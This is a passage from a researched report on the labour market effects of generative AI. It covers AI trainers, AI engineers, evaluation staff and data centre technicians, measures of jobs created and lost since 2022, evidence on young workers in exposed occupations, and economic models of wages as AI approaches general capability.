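People don't appear to settle in these jobs. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Mercor has hired more than 100,000 contractors, over three times the number active in a given week, though some of the inactive ones may be between projects. The Chinese feature follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost content marketing work to ChatGPT and joined a Mercor project to write model answers. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Within days Mercor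 offered her another, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She lost her assignment but stayed in the occupation, and the gap would not appear in annual employment figures.

The backgrounds of AI trainers also suggest high turnover. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid trainers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs. Many of them would presumably leave for a steady job in their own field, so falling numbers of trainers could reflect a better labour market.

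Several companies supply this work, but they depend on a small number of AI developers as customers. In December 2026, Scale AI laid off dozens of employees from the team that serves the leading AI labs (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). The company said it was still investing in that business. The layoffs affected Scale AI's own staff, so they don't show that contract work is shrinking.

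AI probably takes over this role's tasks faster than those of any other role here, because customers are paying to have those tasks automated. Once a lawyer has written criteria for a good contract review, software may be able to apply them to thousands of reviews without the lawyer. The move from general raters to experts fits this pattern, though it could also mean that developers now need both. Each subject may need people only briefly, so the role can last only as long as developers keep finding new subjects to teach.

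### AI engineers and their many variants

"AI engineer" has spread furthest of the technical titles. LinkedIn counts thirteen times as many as in 2023, and the title came first on LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-growing jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*. Social Media Today explains that the list is based on changes to people's profiles, which include updated information as well as new jobs. A software developer who becomes an "AI engineer" without changing jobs may add to the growth.

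The LinkedIn report also says that these roles did not exist five years ago, which is wrong for AI engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a study by Meesters and colleagues of 367 Dutch ads for AI engineers from April 2018 to April 2021. Employers used the title for building models, developing software, or a mixture of both, and it has lasted partly because it can mean so many things. The confusion that Nordfors later found in resumes, where people with AI vocabulary had little else in common, predates ChatGPT.

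A "forward-deployed engineer" works with a customer to get AI software running in the customer's own systems. Palantir used the title long before the AI boom, but other employers have taken it up quickly. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that monthly listings rose by more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025, and that Google is hiring hundreds of these engineers. LinkedIn reports 42-fold growth since 2023. Without the starting numbers, these figures show only that the role is no longer rare.

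The role exists because many companies can't get AI working by themselves. If AI products become easier to install, or customers learn to install them, demand could fall as quickly as it rose. The nearest precedent is prompt engineering, which lost its value partly because models became better at understanding ordinary requests.

Pay is high in the best-known jobs. Axios reports median advertised pay of $223,000 for "member of technical staff", a common title at AI labs for people who combine research and engineering. But in the French survey that ranked prompt engineers last, AI engineers earned about €6,500 less than machine learning engineers, an older title. The newer title does not seem to raise pay there, though seniority may explain the gap.

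The vocabulary around these titles changes much faster than the work, so a label can disappear while the work it described keeps growing. Stetskov lists "context engineering", which became popular in June 2025 as a replacement for prompt engineering, followed by "harness engineering", "loop engineering" in June 2026 and "graph engineering" that July. Within six weeks of the first essay on loop engineering, someone had published a half-joking obituary for it. Most of these terms name ways of working, but they soon appear in courses and can end up in job titles. PYMNTS cites a guide for technology chiefs which concludes that many elaborate titles cover the same three functions: building AI products, training models and keeping the infrastructure running.

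If the job title "AI engineer" disappears, it will most likely be because most software includes AI and employers have gone back to hiring software engineers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 4.2 per cent of postings on Indeed mentioned AI at the end of 2025, a record but still a small share. On that measure, AI skills would have to spread much further before a separate title became redundant.

### Safety and evaluation staff

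Some employers now hire people to find out whether AI systems work and how they fail. Evaluation engineers design tests of a model's reliability, red-teamers try to provoke failures before customers encounter them, and governance staff manage legal and security risks. Rawat found 87 postings for AI safety and alignment researchers in 2024, and similar ads formed a stable cluster by early 2025.

These jobs have begun to spread beyond the companies that build the models. Box, a business software company, told the New York Times in mid-2026 that AI had created 13 new job categories there, including model evaluators. According to PYMNTS, the evaluators' jobs exist because models aren't interchangeable and choosing the wrong one can disrupt operations. Box sells AI products, so its chief executive has a reason to present AI as a source of jobs. The report also doesn't include the number of people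 working in the 13 categories.

Evaluation has a better chance of lasting than prompting did, because it is still needed as models improve. Each new model has to be tested again, and the more a company lets AI do, the more a bad model can hurt it. Software can already grade many kinds of answer, though, so whether people keep the work may depend on whether employers want a person to be responsible for the result. There is too little evidence so far to say whether evaluators stay in the role or whether their pay has held up.

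### Data centre technicians

AI has also increased demand for people who install and repair the computers it runs on. LinkedIn estimates that data centres added more than 600,000 jobs worldwide in the year before its January 2026 report. Technicians, who usually don't need a university degree, were the largest group of hires, at 12 per cent. Hires include people who replace others, so technicians' share of the new jobs may be different.

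Data centre technician jobs are mostly more work in an existing occupation, although the World Economic Forum (2026) presents them as new, AI-enabled jobs. Technicians maintained data centres for decades before chatbots. These jobs may well last longer than those with newer titles because the skills are established, the title describes a recognisable job, and the work includes physical repairs that a chatbot can't do. The main risk is a slowdown in data centre construction. LinkedIn names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the top creators of these jobs, so employment depends heavily on their plans.

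### How titles from earlier technologies fared

Commentators often compare prompt engineers with webmasters, who ran entire websites in the 1990s before companies divided the work among designers, developers and marketing staff. The comparison is plausible, but reliable counts of webmasters are hard to find, so it can't show how fast such a job title disappears.

Better-documented cases suggest that titles used to last much longer. "Comptometer operator" appeared for at least three decades in the newspaper ads that Atalay and Sarada studied, although it depended on a single type of machine. "Web designer" entered the census index in 2000 and now belongs to an occupation with its own code. In a 2025 presentation, LinkedIn listed other titles that it says did not exist in 2000 and are now common, including data scientist, social media manager and full stack engineer (a programmer who works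 on both the visible and hidden parts of a website). The list contains only successes, so it can't show how many titles from the same years failed.

Programmers who knew Adobe Flash are perhaps the closest match to prompt engineers, but they could already program when demand for Flash collapsed. Prompt engineering attracted people partly because it required no coding and little specialised training, as TechSpot notes. People who had learned only to write prompts had much less to fall back on than engineers, who could return to engineering. The low barrier to entry also made the skill unlikely to stay scarce.

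### Why four years is too short

The studies that measure lasting work compare censuses ten years apart or job titles from different decades, but generative AI has been in wide use for only four years. Esposito and Zhang offer a useful comparison with the personal computer, which reached the mass market in 1977. Titles from the preceding decade held a much larger share of American employment in 2000, 23 years after that launch, than in 1990. In 1981, four years after the launch, the index could have shown almost none of this increase.

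AI may well spread faster than computers did, so nobody should expect the same timetable. Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models, and the argument that new jobs take time to appear suits its business. But their basic point about timing doesn't depend on that interest, because the census dates are public.

A short record also makes it harder to confirm that a role has lasted than that it has failed. Atalay and Sarada date a title's exit to the year by which 99 per cent of its ads had appeared. Suppose a title has 100 ads a year from 2023 to 2026. The 396th of its 400 ads appears near the end of 2026, so the method dates its exit to 2026 even if employers keep using the title for decades. A title that collapsed in 2024 would get roughly the right date. Until the record is longer, AI-era roles as a group may therefore look more fragile than they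 are.

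## The balance of work created and lost since 2022

Even if every AI-era role lasts, these roles could employ fewer people than AI puts out of work. To compare the gains with the losses, economists would have to measure both in the same unit from the same starting date. Nobody has done this for the years since 2022, but researchers have proposed a way to do it, and there is partial evidence on both the gains and the losses.

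### The net reinstatement ratio

In November 2026 Esposito and Zhang, who both work at micro1, proposed this measure:

net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours of displaced tasks

A ratio above 1 means additional activities use more paid hours than automation has removed since the starting year. Hours are a better unit than jobs here because many data annotators work only a few hours a week and an employer can cut hours without dismissing anyone. Esposito and Zhang leave out the unpaid time of people starting businesses and would report it separately.

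"Additional activities" seems to be a broader category than new work. If a new software company hires accountants, their hours would presumably count as additional activities, though their job title is old. A ratio above 1 could therefore come partly from more work of existing kinds.

The denominator of the ratio is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many hours people would have spent on the displaced tasks without the technology. Esposito and Zhang therefore built only a rough historical analogue, using the 2024 study's data on 306 occupations from 1990 to 2018. For the numerator, they imputed employment in job titles added since 1990, which came to 32.4 million full-time equivalents. For the denominator, they tried two definitions of lost work.

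| Definition of lost work | Full-time equivalents lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: the fall in employment in occupations that shrank | 11.1 million | 2.92 |
| Relative: the shortfall in occupations that didn't keep pace with total employment | 29.6 million | 1.09 |

The two ratios differ so much because total employment grew. If total employment grows by 30 per cent while one occupation grows from 1 million to 1.1 million workers, that occupation has lost nothing on the absolute definition. On the relative definition, it has lost 200,000 workers, because it would have reached 1.3 million by keeping pace.

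The relative definition is stricter and arguably fairer, since a growing population needs more jobs. But if some occupations fall behind the average, others must exceed it by the same total. The 29.6 million therefore measures how far employment shifted between occupations for any reason, including imports and an ageing population. It also excludes tasks that people lost in occupations that kept growing. Esposito and Zhang say that the 1.09 doesn't measure hours lost to automation.

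The numerator is also uncertain, because imputation gave an estimate of new work since 1970 nearly twice as large as the one from write-ins. If imputation overstates titles added since 1990 by the same proportion, the two ratios drop to about 1.6 and 0.6. New titles may then have offset only part of the relative losses, whereas a ratio of 1.09 would mean they offset all of them.

### Why losses may show up first

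Esposito and Zhang argue that losses appear in the statistics before gains. A software company that already has customers can use AI almost immediately to cut the time people spend answering support tickets. Someone who uses AI to build a new product may have a prototype just as quickly, but still has to make it reliable, get approvals and find customers before hiring anyone.

They find some support for this in the computing era. Between 1978 and 1998, firms founded before 1978 lost a net 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded in 1978 or later gained 43.1 million. In industries more exposed to automation patents, the older firms had already fallen behind by 1982. The estimates of later gains at newer firms in those industries are too imprecise to confirm. New firms also replace old ones over any 20 years, with or without a new technology, so the totals alone don't show that computers caused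 the shift.

The researchers simulated an economy in which AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient over about seven years, to see how late records could distort measures of work created and lost. Paid hours fall slightly, recover, and end up 0.3 per cent higher after 15 years. They then assumed that statistics record the hours lost in existing products at once, but hours in new products only after a delay, as founders' own time and contract work turn into payroll jobs.

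| Average delay in recording new hours | Largest measured fall in hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true path) | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 0.60% | 7.7 |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 9.3 |
| 3 years | 0.99% | 11.7 |

In a workforce of 161 million full-time equivalents, a true loss of about 370,000 would look like a loss of 1 million to 1.6 million.

The simulation shows how large the distortion could be, but its direction follows from the assumption that only the gains arrive late. Payroll records can miss losses too. When a company stops buying articles from a freelance writer, the lost work was never on a payroll. The recovery also depends on how people respond to higher incomes. In a version where the efficiency gain arrives all at once and people choose more leisure as they get richer, hours are still 0.5 per cent lower after 15 years.

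There is some evidence that a lot of work now happens outside payrolls. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million, or 5.1 per cent, in 2024, after growing by 2.7 per cent a year between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that the increase was equivalent to about 1.3 million payroll jobs, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. They assume that the additional businesses take in as much money as the average one, but many are probably smaller, and most businesses without employees are part-time. The figures don't measure how much of the growth came from AI.

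### Payrolls and occupations since ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang also looked for an effect of AI in government records of jobs gained and lost at American workplaces, for 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. They measured each industry's exposure to AI by the share of its workers' tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time. They compared job gains at newly opened workplaces with the net change at existing ones, counting closures.

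Neither job gains nor job losses showed a pattern by exposure to AI. The typical industry gained jobs equal to 16.2 per cent of its 2019 employment at new workplaces and lost 13.6 per cent at existing ones. In industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, gains were 0.2 percentage points higher and losses 1.1 points higher, and both differences could easily be due to chance. For total employment, the data are compatible with anything from about 2.8 points less growth in those industries to 1.1 points more.

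This result is evidence against a sudden shock. In the model, an efficiency gain that arrived all at once would have cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent immediately, and national payrolls show no such drop. But if the same gain were spread over seven years, hours would dip by only 0.23 per cent, far too little for this test to detect. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the records would look the same if AI had had no effect.

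The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each kind of job. Its researchers reasoned in an article for Brookings that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's launch, they found the labour market broadly stable. Fortune (2026) quoted a later report that again found "stability, not major disruption". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, from June 2026, describes only a modest effect on employment, with no unusual change in the occupational mix or in how long people from highly exposed occupations stay unemployed.

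A stable mix does not rule out job losses from AI. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) re-estimates the Budget Lab's comparison to see how large a loss it could have missed. If all the time that workers say AI saves them had turned into lower employment, the effect would have been 0.36 on the paper's scale. The data rule out only effects above 0.39, so even this extreme case remains possible. The calculation depends on strong assumptions, including a rough estimate of how many hours people in each occupation use AI.

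Evidence from Denmark puts a tighter limit on the size of AI's effects. According to Esposito and Zhang, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours there, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after workers adopted AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of lost work comes from one age group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

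Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

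The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate than before in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. The bootmakers' trade in Victorian England shrank in the same way, as young men stopped entering it.

This finding is compatible with the Budget Lab's. In November 2022 the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57 per cent of employment among people aged 22 to 25. If the age group's employment in those occupations had grown by 10 per cent instead of shrinking by 11, it would have had more jobs, by about 12 per cent of its 2022 total. But the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is no more than about 1.2 per cent of all employment in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of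 widespread job losses, as employment in their sample rose by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The main dispute is over whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They also found larger declines in the most AI-exposed jobs among occupations with high sensitivity to interest rates and among those with low sensitivity. However, their measure of that sensitivity is less detailed than their measure of AI exposure, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from others.

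The August 2026 version of the study tests this and other explanations. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms that the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Occupational characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
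| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. With all three controls, the remaining gap isn't reliably different from zero. This could mean that young graduates were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also do best at the kind of codified knowledge taught at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers accept that either explanation is possible.

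The timing also suggests that AI explains only part of the decline in exposed jobs. When the researchers compared workers within the same firm and month, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell in the United States and Britain from 2022, before employers had much time to use ChatGPT.

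The American Enterprise Institute criticised the study for other reasons. It noted that 2022 was an unusual starting point because technology firms were readjusting after the pandemic, that ADP's clients grow faster than the average firm, and that nearly 30 per cent of workers in the data had no recorded job title. The August revision addresses some of these objections. Exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. They also now fill in many missing titles from the same worker's other records. But they concede that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

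Studies of new graduates also disagree. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey and finds no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. The result is the same when it counts people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors. It finds that among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

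The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The unemployment rate is a poor guide to graduates' losses, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed despite losing pay and a first step in a career. An average for all graduates could also hide problems in a few majors.

### More new firms, but not yet more jobs

The earliest evidence of gains concerns people starting businesses, and comes from three studies summarised by Esposito and Zhang. Marchesi and Tang estimate that after ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by more than 10 per cent in the industries where AI can help most with the tasks of founding a firm. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 per cent more startups in industries more exposed to AI, along with growth in employment and wages. Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, at the Census Bureau, found that the number of business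 applications describing plans to develop or use AI jumped in 2023, and that the businesses behind them were more likely than others to become employers.

More firms need not mean more jobs, especially since Bena and colleagues found that the new startups were smaller. If 100 firms with five workers each become 120 firms with four each, the number of jobs falls from 500 to 480. The workplace records to early 2026 show no additional jobs at new workplaces in exposed industries.

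However, those records classify industries by the tasks their employees do, while Marchesi and Tang used the tasks of founders. Esposito and Zhang applied Marchesi and Tang's published scores to the 27 industries in both datasets. New workplaces added more jobs in the industries where AI helps founders most, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Hiring may come later than founding. If it does come, much of it may last, because firms that started between 1978 and 1993, including those that had closed, still had about 80 per cent of their initial employment after five years.

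These jobs could be new kinds of work or more of the existing kinds. For example, a founder who uses AI to open an online shop and then hires a bookkeeper has created a job in an old occupation.

### Sorting the counts of "AI jobs"

Popular counts of jobs created by AI rarely make this distinction. In one widely reported comparison, the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had risen 319,000 above trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

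Dividing the second number by the first gives about 1.5, but this is not a net reinstatement ratio because the two figures measure different things. The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers don't refill, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses among young workers. Goldman's model-based estimate of AI's net drag was about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the roughly 5,000 layoffs a month in the count.

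The count can also be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Much of that drop probably reflects a few large announcements and the reasons companies chose to give, since AI can't have become 30 times less disruptive in five months.

The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has exceeded the broader trend in construction. It would overstate the number of additional jobs if data centres drew electricians away from other building projects. The work does show up in national data. In November 2026, when total American payrolls fell by 6,000, specialist contractors who work on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs. But electricians and steelworkers are old occupations, so this is more of an existing kind of work,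 and each job ends when the building is finished.

LinkedIn's estimate of 1.3 million AI jobs worldwide includes several kinds of work. Its data centre jobs must be a separate count, because removing the annotators leaves only about 526,000 jobs, too few to include them. The table sorts these and the other counts.

| Count | What it covers | New work or more work? |
|---|---|---|
| 319,000 (Goldman Sachs) | American construction jobs linked to data centres, above trend since 2022 | More work |
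| Over 600,000 (LinkedIn) | Data centre jobs added worldwide in a year | Mostly more work |
| 774,000 (LinkedIn) | Data annotators worldwide, 2023–2025 | Probably new work, much of it part-time |
| About 526,000 (LinkedIn) | Other AI jobs worldwide, 2023–2025 | Mixed |
| 1.56 million (Census Bureau) | Additional American businesses without employees in 2024 | Unknown, as is the share due to AI |

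The 526,000 probably covers most of the new work for specialists, including AI engineers and engineers who install AI at customers' sites. But it also includes people who previously did similar work under another job title, and LinkedIn's data can't separate them. Esposito and Zhang cite a similar estimate from Revelio Labs, which analyses online professional profiles. It found that the number of people in AI-related roles grew by 19 per cent between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3 per cent for all other roles. Changes of job title could also explain part of that difference.

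## Whether people keep paid roles as AI improves

Optimists about work under AI usually appeal to history. MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* (2026) reports that Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, said at an event hosted by MIT's Stone Center that "Technology is routinely a net creator of jobs". He cited an estimate that about 60 per cent of today's work is in jobs whose titles first appeared in the past 80 years. He also cited research by a Google colleague, James Manyika, who found that personal computers eliminated 3.5 million American jobs, such as making typewriters, and created 19 million.

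Predictions of the end of work have a poor record. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) goes back to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. In 1965 the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton was largely right about the technology, and more than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance. But demand for radiologists has grown, partly because the population is ageing. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, such as checking patients' histories, deciding which cases are urgent and signing the reports.

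Radiology shows that a capable machine doesn't necessarily eliminate a job. It doesn't show who will do tasks that don't exist yet, because radiology is an old occupation that has grown through more of the same work. People who make the historical argument about new work rarely state its premise, which is that people will be better or cheaper than machines at new tasks when they appear. This was nearly always true in the past because each machine did only a few things. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't do the repairs, bookkeeping and sales that came with the mills. AI systems can learn many kinds of task, possibly including the new tasks they create.

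### The condition for reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo define the reinstatement effect as the creation of new tasks that suit people. Their conclusion that reinstatement always raises the labour share follows from that definition, so it doesn't show that the next new task will suit people.

A machine that can do a task may still be the more expensive choice. In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a firm gives a task to AI only if this is true:

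cost of computing power + cost of human checking and correction < cost of a person doing the whole task

Suppose a task takes a person one hour at $40. If AI needs $5 of computing power and 12 minutes of human checking, the total is $13. The firm uses AI, and 12 minutes of human work remain. If checking takes 54 minutes, the total is $41, and the person keeps the task. More reliable models therefore take over tasks even if computing power gets no cheaper, because their output needs less checking.

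The effect of new tasks on people's share of income depends on how many of those tasks people do. Suppose an economy spends equally on 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. AI takes over 6 of the people's tasks, which leaves them with 54. Six new tasks also replace 6 that machines used to do, so the total stays at 100. If people do all the new tasks, they return to 60 tasks and 60 per cent of income. If they do half, they have 57 tasks. If AI does all six from the start, people stay at 54, even though as many new tasks appeared as people lost.

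More generally, people keep their position if:

number of new tasks × share of them that people get ≥ number of tasks people lose

People could therefore keep the same number of tasks while getting only half of the new ones if 12 appeared each round instead of six. If six appeared and people got half, they would have three fewer tasks after each round and none after 20 rounds. The census index can't show the share of new tasks that people get.

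Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) also describes how the creation of new tasks could catch up with automation. In its model, inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. Automation makes labour cheaper, so inventors gain less from replacing workers and more from finding new uses for them. The two kinds of invention can then keep pace with each other indefinitely, unless machines become so cheap relative to wages that the economy ends up automating everything.

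### How long new work stays with people

Even if people get every new task, they may not keep it for long. The following illustration connects that duration to the number of people in new work:

share of workers in new work ≈ yearly inflow × years the work stays human

Suppose 0.4 per cent of workers enter newly created kinds of work each year. If people keep each kind of work for 30 years before machines take it over, new work eventually employs 12 per cent of workers. If they keep it for three years, it employs 1.2 per cent.

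This is not a forecast, because it assumes that the inflow and the size of the workforce stay constant, that each new kind of work employs the same number of people until machines take it over all at once, and that enough time has passed for the oldest kinds to have disappeared. In reality, new titles usually start small, gain workers for years and then gradually lose them.

The annual inflow of 0.4 per cent is based on historical estimates. Lin estimates that titles from the 1990s accounted for 4.4 per cent of jobs in 2000, which implies about 0.4 per cent a year. The share of workers whose write-ins matched titles added between 1970 and 2018 was 18.3 per cent, which implies about the same rate, although that share leaves out new work that had already disappeared. The 2024 study's imputed figure for the 1990s implies more than 1 per cent a year. That rate would nearly triple both results,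 but work that lasts 30 years would still employ ten times as many people as work that lasts three.

The two durations take time to produce different results:

| Years since the inflow began | Share in new work if it lasts 30 years | Share in new work if it lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 12.0% | 1.2% |

Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years, so even perfect counts of people in AI-era roles could hardly distinguish the two cases yet. The durations are plausible extremes, since employers advertised for comptometer operators for at least three decades, while the title of prompt engineer rose and faded within about two years.

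A faster inflow could make up for a shorter duration, but it would have to be ten times as fast. Four per cent of workers would have to enter a brand-new kind of work every year and leave it three years later. They would also have only three years to earn back the cost of learning each skill.

### Machines that take the new tasks too

The economist Daniel Susskind calls the pessimistic case "asymptotic task encroachment". As Autor and colleagues describe it, machines take over an ever larger set of tasks until the labour share approaches zero. New tasks may keep appearing, but machines take those too, so in the 100-task economy the share of new tasks that go to people would keep falling. Autor and colleagues add that pay for a given amount of work would drop to the cost of a machine that could do it. That cost keeps falling, so the pay may not be enough to live on.

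The "lump of labour" objection doesn't refute Susskind's argument, which allows the amount of work to grow without limit as long as machines are the cheaper way to do it. The argument fits the past less well, because the labour share has risen in some decades and fallen in others. It therefore depends on AI being different from earlier machines.

This time might be different, partly because new jobs may need few new abilities. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the ones O*NET lists. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to aim for, writes and enters a prompt, reads and evaluates the result, decides whether to try again and shares the final version. People did all of these things long before chatbots. On this account, new work is a new combination of old abilities, so an AI system that already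 had all of them could do a new job as soon as the job appeared.

The cost of splitting up a job's tasks can protect the job for a while, but Korinek and Suh count planning and keeping track of a plan among the atomistic tasks that make up work. If they are right, this protection lasts only until AI can also coordinate the tasks.

### When wages fall

Korinek and Suh study what happens to pay as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do all the tasks that people can do. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need for each and assume that machines can do ever more demanding ones. Tasks complement one another, so producing more of one makes the others more valuable. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, their formulas become:

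output per worker = A ÷ (m²/K + (1 − m)²)

wage = A × (1 − m)² ÷ (m²/K + (1 − m)²)²

Here m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital per worker, and A is the general level of productivity. The formulas hold when K is greater than m ÷ (1 − m). Below that level, there is too little capital to use machines for every task they can do, so people and machines compete for the same tasks. The wage and the return on a unit of capital then both equal A.

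Korinek and Suh start with m at 0.608 and K at 4.6, which gives workers 66 per cent of income. The table shows the formulas' results for other values.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Wage (start = 100) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 4.6 | 36 | 18% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 119 | 37% |

In the fourth row, pay has fallen by almost two thirds, even though nearly a fifth of tasks still can't be done by machines. Displaced workers crowd into those tasks until one more worker there adds no more than one more machine would elsewhere. In the last row, capital has doubled. Machines then produce so much that the work only people can do becomes scarce again, and pay rises above its starting level. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

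They simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
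| Bout of automation | Machines take many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios span the 5-to-20-year range that Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023. The fourth scenario matters most for new work, because in it wages collapse and then recover without anyone inventing a new task. A recovery in pay would therefore not prove that new kinds of work had caused it.

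The results depend on what else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even under business as usual. When they let AI speed up research, wages can instead grow faster and faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, concludes that policy has to be adaptable because the outcomes differ so much.

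In its basic form, the model also assumes that all workers have the same skills. When skills differ, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn ever more while most people's pay falls to the return on capital. The average wage could then rise even though most workers earn less.

### What a person is worth when computing power can do the work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from the point reached in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, asks what people would still do and what they would earn.

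Whether people keep paid roles depends on the kind of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food, advancing science and maintaining security, is essential for growth. If its supply stopped growing, either the economy would stall or its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's tentative examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

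Pay in both kinds of work has a ceiling:

wage ≤ value of the computing power needed to do the same work

Suppose it takes $15 of computing power to replicate an hour of a translator's work. No employer will pay a translator more than $15 an hour, but one may pay up to that much, because hiring the translator frees the computing power for something else. People therefore keep jobs that AI can do. Supplementary work stays with people only if they do it for less than the computing power would cost, since otherwise employers would automate it.

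Economists often answer fears about capable machines with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two countries both gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one is better at producing everything. By the same logic, people should always be able to specialise in something, even if machines are better at everything. Restrepo replies that the principle doesn't protect the price of what people specialise in. If only people did some bottleneck work, their fixed numbers would hold back an economy whose computing power kept growing. Owners of computing power would eventually put some of it into that work, and the cost of the computing power needed would then set the work's price.

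As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls even if pay doesn't. If people's work is equivalent to 10 units of computing power and machines supply 90, workers get at most 10 per cent of income. If machines supply 900, workers get at most 1.1 per cent. This cap may stay high for a long time. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so several billion brains still have at least thousands of times the capacity of all computers. But AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for many kinds of work, in which case the cap would fall sooner.

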